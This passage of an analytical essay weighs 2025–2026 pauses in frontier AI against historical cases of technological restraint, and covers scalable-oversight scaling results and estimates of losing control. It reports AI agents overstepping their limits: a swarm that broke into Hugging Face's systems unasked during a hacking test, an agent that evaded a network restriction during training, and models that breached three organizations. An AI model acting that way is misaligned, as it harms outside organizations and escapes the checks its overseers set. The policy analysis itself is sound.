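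This exit condition resembles the one the 2015 summit set for heritable editing, and it is just as unclear who would declare a consensus. Opinion polls can at least measure public support. In a survey the institute published with the statement, 64 per cent of American adults thought that superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. Scientific consensus is harder to reach, and even Asilomar ended without one on the size of the risk. Someone who thinks superintelligence might kill everyone can reasonably ask for more than Asilomar did, but the prohibition would probably last a long time.

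### Tegmark's "Compton constant"

In May 2025 Tegmark told the *Guardian* that companies building superintelligence should first calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that people will lose control of it. He wanted companies to give a percentage instead of saying they felt good about their work, and he thought that if several of them reached similar figures, it would create the political will for international rules. The name refers to the limit that, according to Pearl Buck, Arthur Compton set on the risk of atmospheric ignition, though no wartime calculation of that probability is known.

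Tegmark had helped to attempt part of the calculation. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in four games. In one, for example, the supervisor had to find a flaw that the stronger model had hidden in computer code. They expressed the difference in ability in Elo points, the scale that chess players use. On that scale, the weaker player's expected share of the points is

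$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{\,d/400}}$$

where *d* is the gap in rating. With a gap of 400 points, *E* is one in 11, or about 9 per cent.

They then modelled a plan in which people trust one system to supervise a slightly stronger one, which supervises the next, and so on. If the last system is 400 points above the first supervisor, they calculated that supervision would have a 51.7 per cent chance of succeeding in the debating game, 13.5 per cent in the social deception game Mafia, 10.0 per cent in the game of hidden code flaws and 9.4 per cent in a war game. Tegmark himself has estimated the Compton constant at above 90 per cent.

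The chance of failure ranges from 48 to 91 per cent depending on the game, and nobody knows which game most resembles supervising a superintelligence. A full calculation would also need to account for how large the gap would be, whether the system would try to escape supervision, and how often one failure would lead to a permanent loss of control, all of which are unknown.

Assuming the worst, as the ignition physicists did, would not help here, because AI researchers know of no law comparable to the conservation of energy that limits what a system can do. Surveys are no substitute for such a law, since they collect opinions. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent gave a 5 per cent chance of extinction or a similarly bad outcome, and many gave much higher or lower figures. Any very low estimate would also be open to Ord and colleagues' objection that the chance of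 an error in the argument behind it is greater than the estimate itself.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the idea of a fixed probability, which he compares to rolling dice. He argues that developers can change the odds by how carefully they train, inspect and hold back their models. He is right that the probability would not be constant, but a company could still estimate the risk of its present plan. Doing so would force it to write down assumptions that others could challenge. If no number can be agreed on, that may be the most useful thing Tegmark's proposal could achieve.

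### What the companies stopped in 2026

In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause if it could not meet its own safety requirements for more capable models. It dropped the promise on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). OpenAI announced a voluntary pause within six months, although the newsletter Transformer had titled its report on Anthropic's change *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

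*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) adds that the company was also slowing the release of new models. The cause was an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. During a test of their hacking ability, a swarm of OpenAI's agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had asked them to.

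The August pause was narrower than these headlines suggested. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models meant for release. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August.

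The Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that on 20 September, about three weeks after that run began, an agent in training got around a network restriction and questioned an outside chatbot, and that OpenAI then stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead connected the pause to incidents that summer in which agents had probed American government websites. Days later, Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) reported that the company would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned.

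In July Anthropic disclosed that its own Claude models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests. On 31 August it reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise. On 30 November it announced a longer delay, this time to pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of text.

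| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Exit condition | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Attack on Hugging Face | Reinforcement learning for models meant for release, and the largest planned run | Two weeks; the large run waited until 28 August | OpenAI's judgment of its own safeguards | OpenAI decided so and resumed |
| OpenAI, September | Agent evaded a network restriction | Training, testing and tool use for its most capable models | Unclear | OpenAI confident that it had added enough safeguards | Unclear |
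| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra | Model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in tests | Public release planned for October | Open-ended | None reported | Unclear |
| Anthropic, summer | Followed breaches of three organizations | Riskier training environments and external hacking evaluations | Several weeks | None reported | Unclear |
| Anthropic, pretraining | A higher internal standard; no incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | Anthropic satisfied with its progress on safety and security | Not yet |
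| Anthropic, releases | Detection of misuse not good enough | General release of new frontier models | Open-ended | Better detection of misuse | Not by 30 November |

The September incident is evidence that OpenAI ended its first pause too early, or at least that its new safeguards missed something. By 30 November its leaders were describing the second pause as a sacrifice they had made, which suggests it was over. But press reports of their remarks give no restart date and do not explain which safeguards were enough.

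The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic used its delay to move staff to security and monitoring, and to fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the models' abilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100 other employees would follow. Smaller research runs continued, which will recover some of the lost time.

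In February Anthropic had withdrawn its promise to pause, and then in the autumn it paused without one. The delay shows that a company can hold back without a rule requiring it. But the old promise tied a pause to requirements written in advance, so outsiders could have argued that the company was breaking it. They have much less basis for objecting if Anthropic decides in January that it has done enough.

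### From the employees' statement to a speed limit

The companies' pauses did not bind their rivals. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies raised this problem in a statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. Because each company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone, the employees asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of AI development.

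The signers wanted the option to slow down but did not ask anyone to do so yet, which partly explains how Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao could all sign. Some went further in personal comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and wrote that survival required coordinating to slow it down.

On 12 September Amodei called for the slowdown itself. One reason was recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which then helps build its successor. The other was the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought researchers could greatly reduce the risk if slowing down gave them even an extra year or two.

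His first essay set out three steps:

- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the access of an employee, much as bank supervisors do, and check whether it kept its commitments.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Some of this would need government help, because competition law restricts what rivals may agree among themselves.
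- Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify them.

Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step at once. Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, while Musk wrote only that "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither man endorsed the whole plan. In October Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, assess its models and safety practices. METR reported the next month that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI.

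Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, proposed an American law under which companies would assess risks before training a model, before using it internally and before selling it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and a regulator could forbid the release of one that was too dangerous. Evaluators inside the companies would become compulsory. The regulator would also set capability levels that no company could pass without suitable safeguards. This would be closer to the approval a drug company needs before selling a drug, except that some checks would apply before the product existed.

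The remaining proposal was a speed limit on self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one, and the regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version, which exempts work on safety and security.

Amodei compares the wait to the control rods of a nuclear reactor. The comparison is loose, because control rods absorb neutrons so that each round of fissions causes fewer new ones, whereas a waiting period lengthens the time between generations of models without reducing the gain from each. If a company took 90 days to develop each new model, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about a sixth and a 90-day wait would double it.

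The rule would matter most if AI made development very fast, because the wait would set a minimum length for each development cycle. A company could go through at most 26 generations a year with a wait of 14 days, six with 60 days and four with 90. Somebody would still have to decide which models are significantly more capable and which research counts as safety work. A better way to train models, for instance, can improve both safety and capability.

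### OpenAI's cap and how to measure it

A few hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a different kind of limit, on how far superintelligence may exceed people. They argued that even a system that shared human aims might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. Developers could raise the limit as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each threshold, they would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, starting with the ability to reliably monitor what a model was doing.

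Altman's proposal puts the burden of proof on the developer and sets a condition for ending each stop, at least in outline. He called it "a high-level idea" in a post that NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reprints. UA.News notes that the proposal, unlike Amodei's, leaves open what governments would do and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

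Thresholds need a measure of capability. OpenAI suggests using perplexity alongside other tests, and calls it the closest thing it has to a model's IQ. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The model reads the text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible next token. If *pᵢ* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and there are *N* tokens, then

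$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

A model that gave each correct token a probability of one in ten would have a perplexity of 10. Lower is better.

Pachocki published OpenAI's own measurements in November, although they help competitors see where the company stands. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who welcomed the publication, lists the main difficulties (*OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). One is that companies divide text into tokens differently. For example, two models might predict a passage equally well, so that the logarithms in the formula add up to −200 for both. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 80, their perplexities are about 7.4 and 12.2. Counting characters instead of tokens would correct this, but companies would also have to agree on a test text that none of their models had seen.

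The other, more serious difficulty is that perplexity measures only what a model learns in pretraining, and much of the recent progress has come later. On OpenAI's graph, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little, though they came out almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have treated them as nearly equal, even though the later model could do far more. It would have been a poor guide to danger in the period when models learned to act as agents. Perplexity may work better now that pretraining is improving quickly again, but a limit would still have to rely in good part on the "other evaluations" that OpenAI mentions.

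Altman and Brockman also wrote that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it if that meant losing human control. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that they asked other developers to make the same commitment. In Buck's article, Compton expressed nearly the same preference about the bomb, but no one in either case specified who would recognize when to give up.

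### The case against slowing down

President Trump has rejected slowing down, largely because he sees AI as a contest with China. His administration titled its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In late September 2026 he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News, although he also signed a voluntary safety accord with six technology companies that week.

Amodei's own figures partly support this argument. In a passage quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), he says the American lead over Chinese models is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A six-week delay uses up between a tenth and a quarter of that. Three successive 90-day waits would take about nine months, which could be all of it. He replies that the United States can preserve its lead in other ways, such as restricting exports of advanced chips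 and stopping foreign companies from copying American models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* describes these measures as part of his first plan. If they work, the United States could slow down modestly and keep its lead. A long slowdown would probably need China's agreement, and neither country has a proven way to check what the other is training.

A second objection concerns motives. In 2025 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to achieve regulatory capture, in which a leading company shapes the rules to keep competitors out. His supporters gained an argument in October 2026, when a draft bill that Anthropic had promoted in Congress became public. An Anthropic lobbyist then promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The economist Alex Tabarrok replies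 that capture usually happens slowly and privately, whereas people are arguing about AI rules in public and most of them distrust the industry.

Amodei's second essay counts against the simplest version of the charge. He wants states to stay free to pass stricter laws, and thinks that complying with a federal law should not protect a company from lawsuits. A firm that only wanted to shield itself would hardly ask for either. But even sincerely proposed rules can favour large companies, because new competitors would find it harder to pay for audits and security. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports a further criticism from Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of a video start-up, who says that Amodei writes at length about controlling AI but never discusses how to control the officials who could shut it down.

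Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, argued in June 2025 that safety comes from developing AI in the open, where others can examine it, and that nobody should have to trust a company that works in secret. He accused Amodei of believing that AI is so frightening that only Anthropic should build it, which Anthropic denied. Openness helps outsiders find faults, but a model released openly cannot be recalled if it proves dangerous. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the matter, because it sells more chips if more companies train models.

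Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September 2026 that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and noted that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). On this view, each company can judge when its product is ready. That is reasonable for harms to the company's own customers, but the attack on Hugging Face harmed an outsider and happened before OpenAI had released the agents.

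Not all companies have paused. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, by Freedom Bunker's count. OpenAI said it had made its own decisions without knowing whether rivals followed similar standards, and that the September pause had a "real competitive cost".

### The case that the pauses are too weak

Other critics think the companies have barely slowed down. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 when he ought to stop. After the second essay, he raised the slower speed to 85 (Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). He supposes it would take six more generations of Claude, once self-improvement takes off, to reach the level he fears. Waiting 14 days each time would add 84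 days. Even the waits that Amodei wants in law would add only 12 to 18 months.

That is close to the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for, so the two men disagree mainly about whether it would be enough. Amodei believes companies can make AI safe through careful work if they have somewhat more time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. He supports much of the proposed law but considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" for what is coming. If nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence, a fixed delay may end before anyone has learned how.

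Tech Trenches questions whether the delay is real, since nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or can tell when the work is good enough. The company had also disclosed the delay a month earlier, as a business risk in the investor document it filed on 26 October, before its shares began trading on 19 November. Tech Trenches accepts that something was postponed, because a false statement in such a document carries legal risk, but notes that the products earning money that quarter came out on schedule.

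A reader commenting on StanislavKrym's post counters that moving so many researchers from capabilities to safety is itself a sacrifice. Evaluators with an employee's access could check the delay and the 14-day wait, which is a good reason to want them in every company. But they could only report what they found, and Anthropic still decides whether to begin pretraining in January or wait longer.

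## What decided whether a delay happened and how it ended

The table compares the AI pauses with the earlier cases.

| Case | What people feared | What stopped | Who decided | Evidence | What ended the stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atmospheric ignition, 1942–45 | A bomb would set the air burning | Nothing, as far as anyone knows | Project physicists, in secret | Energy calculations, without measured fusion rates for nitrogen | There was no stop |
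| Colliders, 1999–2008 | Strangelets, vacuum decay, black holes | Nothing | The laboratories | Theory and the record of cosmic rays | There was no stop |
| New drugs in the US, since 1962 | Harm to patients | Sale of each new drug | The FDA | Animal tests and trials in people | Approval, one drug at a time |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Engineered bacteria would spread disease | Two kinds of experiment | Scientists in the field | Expert judgment, with few data | Agreement on containment |
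| H5N1 flu, 2012–13 | An altered virus would escape, or someone would misuse it | Work on making H5N1 spread between mammals | Flu researchers | Disputed | The researchers judged their aims largely met |
| US virus funding, 2014–17 | The same, for flu, SARS and MERS | New federal money for some projects | The US government | Risk estimates millions of times apart | A new review procedure |
| Heritable genome editing, since 2015 | Harm to children and their descendants | Pregnancies with edited embryos | Summit organizers and national lawmakers | Editing errors in embryos | Still in force, though He Jiankui broke it in 2018 |
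| Mirror bacteria, since 2024 | Infections that natural defences could not stop | Efforts to build a mirror cell | Scientists, then some funders | Experiments on parts of cells | Still in force |
| Frontier AI, 2019–26 | Misuse, and later loss of control | Particular releases and training runs | Each company for itself | Tests and incidents | The company's own judgment, where the stop has ended |

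Popular accounts tend to exaggerate how much work stopped. The host introducing a radio report by Greenfieldboyce (2025), *Scientists to meet 50 years after conference that set limits*, said that researchers had "voluntarily stopped work" in the 1970s, but most of them had put off only two kinds of experiment. More surprisingly, drugs are the only case in which a stop regularly ends because somebody has tested the product and found it acceptable.

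Writers on the subject have offered several explanations for why some technologies wait and others do not. None of them fits every row.

### Who could act, and what they stood to gain

A stop is easier to arrange among a few people who know one another, but only once they want to stop. Eleven scientists signed the Berg letter, 39 signed the flu moratorium and 38 signed the warning about mirror life. Nothing stopped in the cases with the fewest actors. A single project controlled the American bomb, and a single laboratory controlled each collider. Delays can also hold among many actors, as drug approval has bound a whole industry for decades, though one defector was enough to break the norm on heritable editing. In September 2026 the heads of three AI companies agreed publicly within a weekend that the pace should slow, but they have not stopped together.

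A second explanation is that people give up a technology when little money depends on it. The advocacy newsletter Biosafety Now calls mirror life "an easy target" for the scientists who condemned it at Asilomar in 2025. AI companies, by contrast, have hundreds of billions of dollars of investment at stake, as the host Scott Detrow noted in a radio interview with Brumfiel (2026), *What to make of warnings that AI may pose an existential threat*. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) describes how England tried to keep its industrial technologies from spreading abroad but hardly slowed their spread. However, England wanted to protect its lead, and other countries had no reason to help.

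The amount of money at stake seems to matter less than whether the people who would earn it also make the decision. Drug companies have to wait even when they stand to make large profits, while the collider laboratories went ahead with no product to sell. Merrell badly wanted to sell thalidomide but could not make that decision itself, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves when to resume training.

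The third explanation is rivalry between states, as in the bomb project. *The Closing Window* (2026), a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, argues that a state that slows down alone risks falling behind, so lasting restraint requires international verification. A government can also penalize a company for holding back. El Español reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for war and that the US government then treated the company as a national security risk, although that dispute was about military use, not the pace of development.

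The Manhattan Project went ahead with the Trinity test ten weeks after Germany surrendered, while the war against Japan continued. In 1974, during the Cold War, American biologists put off making new antibiotic-resistant bacteria while the Soviet Union was secretly setting up a programme to make them. Few of the biologists can have known about it. Whether people delay a technology may therefore depend more on what they believe about their rivals than on what the rivals are doing.

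### Who raised the alarm

Berg and Adamala were persuasive partly because they were warning about their own work. AI Impacts, a research group that examines the future of AI, summarized three historical studies in *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* The summary argues that scientists have the most influence over a technology early on, when officials and the public tend to defer to what they take to be the scientific view.

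Teller was also an insider, but his question did not stop any work. He Jiankui carried on despite objections from several colleagues. Outsiders have sometimes succeeded, as the Cambridge city council did when it halted some recombinant DNA work in 1976. Even the insiders at Asilomar felt outside pressure. The Los Angeles Times article *DNA scientists once halted their own apocalyptic research* (2023), by a journalist who covered the conference, describes an implicit fear that Congress would impose much stricter rules if the researchers did not write their own.

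Insiders who ask for a stop are less convincing when they might profit from it. The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026) lists the suspected motives of the AI leaders, who may want relief from a ruinously expensive race, a cosy cartel with captured regulators, or a way to head off rules written by others. The column calls these suspicions natural but still supports a slowdown, because the risks are unknown, perhaps huge, and hard to contain. That reply is sound as far as it goes, since self-interested people can be right about a danger, but someone else should check the terms of the stop.

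### Tests and exit conditions

Whether people can easily test a hazard affects how a delay ends more than whether it begins. Biologists relaxed the recombinant DNA rules after feeding engineered bacteria to mice. Flu researchers cannot measure how an altered virus spreads among people, and their dispute over the risk outlasted both pauses in the research. The lack of a safe test did not prevent either pause, and it is one reason scientists gave up trying to make mirror bacteria.

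*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) presents an economic model in which people learn about a technology both by developing it further and by waiting. Further development is risky because nobody can undo it. Waiting postpones the benefits but keeps open the option of halting if the news is bad. A delay is therefore worth more if people can learn about the technology during it without developing it further.

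On this reasoning, *Technology Speed Limits* argues that the 2023 call for an AI pause was premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had done no significant harm and people had learned a great deal by building them. The paper appeared in June 2026, a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so testing an AI system is not always safe either.

Outsiders can more easily tell whether a stop has ended for the stated reason when they can check the condition for ending it. For example, anyone could see that the American government had published the review procedure it promised in 2014, but people outside Anthropic cannot judge in the same way whether the company is "satisfied" with its progress on security.

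But a clear condition does not ensure that a stop begins. The 2023 letter specified how long developers should pause and which model they should not exceed, and no major laboratory complied. A vague condition can prolong a stop, as the demand for a "broad societal consensus" on heritable editing may be doing. A condition can also be easy to check but have little to do with the danger, as in 2017, when the funding pause ended while risk estimates still differed widely.

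### The power to refuse

The best-supported explanation is that delays depended on some body having the power to block a technology and enforce that decision. This accounts for drug approval, which has lasted despite large profits, many competing companies and constant pressure to go faster. It also fits the failure to prevent heritable genome editing, where nobody outside He Jiankui's project was responsible for checking it in advance. AI Impacts adds that regulators have a strong incentive to use this power because they are blamed more for allowing something harmful than for delaying something useful, as Friedman observed of drug approval.

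A regulator with the legal power to block a technology can still fail to stop it if it depends on the company for information. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the Boeing 737 Max as a failure of self-regulation, in which pressure to catch up with Airbus led Boeing to hide the aircraft's limitations. The American aviation regulator could have refused to certify the aircraft, but it relied on Boeing for information and certified it.

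Governments can also weaken a regulator. *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025) argues that the push to power AI data centres is undermining nuclear safety regulation. The explanation also leaves open why a country creates such a regulator. In the American case, thalidomide was a large part of the reason. AI Impacts calls such events "warning shots" and finds that opponents of a technology cite them decades later, but it cannot tell whether the events caused the opposition or only gave opponents good examples.

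### Maas's list and the AI Impacts studies

Matthijs Maas compiled the broadest survey of technologies that people held back. He has described it as a list of about 160 candidate cases, many of which still need much more analysis. He acknowledges that his ratings of how strong the restraint was, and how well it would transfer to advanced AI, are subjective.

The cases vary widely. Maas mentions in his Verfassungsblog essay that weavers worked for five thousand years before anyone introduced the flying shuttle in 1733. English investors did not invest in mechanized sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. States abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. Edward Teller's plan for a 10,000-megaton bomb, 200 times as powerful as the Tsar Bomba, never got past the design stage.

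Maas names three features that seem to have helped individual countries or organizations hold back:

- The route to the technology was long and its payoff uncertain, with no profitable uses along the way.
- One institution controlled the work.
- The public disliked the idea.

He thinks these are absent or weaker in AI. The first fits mirror bacteria well and distinguishes them from AI, where a company can sell each model while developing the next. It does not fit recombinant DNA, which was cheap and quick to use when researchers stopped. Having a single party in control did not delay the Trinity test, although it would have made a stop easier to order.

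AI Impacts chose fewer cases and studied them more closely. Its researcher Jeffrey Heninger looked for technologies that people had a strong incentive to pursue but held back from because of harm to others. The first was geoengineering by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates the direct cost at $1 billion to $10 billion a year and the worldwide benefit by mid-century at $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year.

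Before 2006, a taboo limited research on geoengineering to one or two papers a year. Then Paul Crutzen, a prominent atmospheric scientist, broke the taboo, and by 2009 more than 50 papers were appearing each year. Researchers have tried to arrange two outdoor experiments since 2010, but neither took place, because most climate scientists oppose geoengineering and environmental groups campaign against specific trials. Governments say they cannot use geoengineering without evidence that it is safe, but opponents prevent the experiments that might provide it.

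Many countries built nuclear power plants and later turned against them or made them very expensive to build. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that some countries accept losses of billions or tens of billions of dollars a year, and thousands or tens of thousands of lives, by doing without nuclear power. In 1973 American planners expected it to supply 55.8 per cent of the country's electricity by 2000. The actual share has been about 20 per cent since the late 1980s, according to AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, in which Heninger attributes the shortfall to regulation.

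The third study concerns human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought Covid-19 vaccines forward by more than a month, but the first one for Covid-19 took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way. The review boards that must approve research on people are wary of harming volunteers, and nobody holds them responsible for patients who die waiting.

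The estimates in these studies are rough. AI Impacts says earlier vaccines could have saved "many thousands" of lives, but its own table, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, gives between 100,000 and a million for the same case.

The group mainly doubts that those who held back would have gained much themselves. A large country might gain about $10 billion a year from geoengineering, at most a hundredth of the estimated worldwide benefit. A vaccine maker would not necessarily have earned more by selling its doses two months sooner. If nobody could collect most of the value, these people resisted a much smaller temptation than the headline figures suggest. An AI company can charge for its product, so it probably faces a stronger temptation.

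### What a list of restrained technologies cannot show

Maas and Heninger looked for technologies that people had held back, which limits what anyone can learn from the features those technologies share. Suppose eight of ten restrained technologies had few developers, and so did 800 of 1,000 technologies that nobody restrained. Then people restrained 8 of the 808 technologies with few developers and 2 of the 202 with many. Both rates are about 1 per cent, so the number of developers made no difference.

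To avoid the mistake, a researcher would have to include technologies that nobody tried to stop, and failed attempts to stop a technology, such as England's. The cases in the table are a little better, since two of them involved no stop. But all nine are well known because somebody raised an alarm, and nine is too few to distinguish between seven explanations.

It is also hard to tell why people gave up a technology. Maas suggests that electric cars lost ground in the early twentieth century because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but the poor range of the batteries seems at least as good an explanation. American utilities cancelled nuclear plants partly because electricity demand after the early 1970s grew more slowly than they had forecast. Counting such cases as examples of caution makes restraint look easier than it is.

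Maas points to an error in the opposite direction. People forget the weapons that states never built, so restraint may be more common than it looks. When a state gives up a promising weapon because of the risk, later observers often assume that the weapon would never have worked. Both errors are plausible, and nobody has gone through the 160 cases carefully enough to say which is larger.

Heninger's claim in *Muddling Along* is more modest, and most of this does not undermine it. He argues that regulation can stall one industry for about 50 years while the rest of society carries on, without a world government or a police state, and a few examples are enough to show that this is possible. He also says that effective bans take a concerted effort. His evidence on weapons is mixed. Only about ten countries have nuclear weapons, far fewer than could build them, but the Soviet Union signed a treaty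 against biological weapons and went on developing them.

### Five conditions, and a delay that holds without them

Mint's *AI has gotten away without the self-restraints that scientists employ* gives the most definite explanation, a list of five conditions that made the halt on mirror bacteria hold. According to the column, the halt might have failed if any one of them had been missing, and AI meets none. The table applies the conditions to three other cases.

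| Condition | Mirror bacteria | Recombinant DNA, 1974 | US drug approval | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The field agreed that nobody could contain the harm | Largely | No, experts disagreed | No, most harm falls on those who take the drug | No |
| No commercial money in the dangerous capability | Yes | Very little, though Stanford sought a patent | No | No |
| A community small enough to coordinate | Yes | Yes | No | Few leading companies, but a large and divided field |
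| No state had staked its position on getting there first | Yes | Not openly | Largely | No |
| The pioneers gave up their own work | Yes | Some of it, for a time | No, the law makes companies wait | No, though some now want to slow down |

Drug approval meets at most one of the five conditions clearly, yet it has lasted far longer than the halt on mirror bacteria, so the conditions are not necessary for every delay. They may still be necessary for a voluntary stop, because if nobody can compel the people doing the work, they will stop only if they agree with one another and have little to lose. However, recombinant DNA researchers stopped without agreeing about the danger.

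The column concludes that the mirror life precedent is admirable but that AI cannot follow it, except perhaps in narrow areas such as AI that designs organisms on its own. A broad pause in AI would also slow work in other sciences that use it. The column instead recommends tests of what models can do, openness after release, and more skilled regulators. But if companies will not hold back voluntarily, the comparison with drugs supports a stronger measure, a regulator with the power to refuse approval.

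### The dispute over Asilomar

In October 2026 American public radio presented Asilomar as a lesson for the AI companies. Fountain (2026), in *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause*, describes the AI race as a collective-action problem, in which nobody wants to slow down unless everyone does, and says biologists once solved a similar problem. Homeland Security News Wire credits Asilomar with keeping research from getting ahead of safety, but doubts the method would work in a "gold rush", arguing that commercial rivals rarely restrain themselves, though scientific rivals may.

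The two views differ over what a participant gains by going ahead alone. Suppose two laboratories each get a benefit of 3 if both wait and 1 if both go ahead, and a laboratory that waits alone gets nothing. If going ahead alone is worth 2, each prefers to wait as long as the other does, so a promise that both trust is enough. If going ahead alone is worth 5, each does better by cheating, and the agreement holds only if cheating carries a penalty of more than 2.

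A researcher who defied the 1974 moratorium in biology might have gained a paper, but would have risked a ruined reputation and perhaps a lost grant. An AI company that keeps training while its rivals wait could gain more, because it could win their customers. Anthropic still delayed pretraining without waiting for anyone else, which suggests that the gain from racing is not always decisive, at least over six weeks.

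Commercial interests were present at Asilomar too. Scientists from Merck, General Electric and Searle attended, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books, and *Money and murder* (Cobb, 2025) describes the excitement about using engineered bacteria to make drugs such as insulin. But no company yet had a product to protect. The best-known breach of the later guidelines came during the race to clone the insulin gene, which supports the sceptics.

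Observer's *When the Future Came to City Hall* (2026) argues that the Cambridge review board of 1976 is more instructive than Asilomar, because residents who would have to live with the results weighed the evidence. This answers the objection that the scientists at Asilomar were judging their own field, and the city could enforce its decision. But a city's rules apply only within its limits, and an AI company can train a model almost anywhere with enough electricity and chips.

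Whether Asilomar succeeded depends on the standard. *The Asilomar Conference*, a case study in reducing risk, separates several questions that people usually treat as one: whether the predicted danger was real, whether the prediction was reasonable at the time, whether the plan helped, and whether it would have helped if the danger had been as great as people feared. The last question matters most for anyone who expects AI to be very dangerous. It cannot be answered from the history of recombinant DNA, because the danger turned out to be small and the plan never faced a serious hazard.

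### Nuclear history as a model

Nuclear history involved the commercial and military rivalry that Asilomar lacked, and many researchers have studied it for lessons for AI governance. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 of these works, which cover early attempts to control the technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions, and the safety of power plants.

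In 1946 the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, proposing an international organization that would control nuclear raw materials and have a monopoly on dangerous nuclear activities. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it saw it as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They think a plan for AI that locked in one country's lead would seem just as unfair to its rivals. Amodei's proposal is open to the same objection because it combines a slowdown with measures to preserve the American advantage over China.

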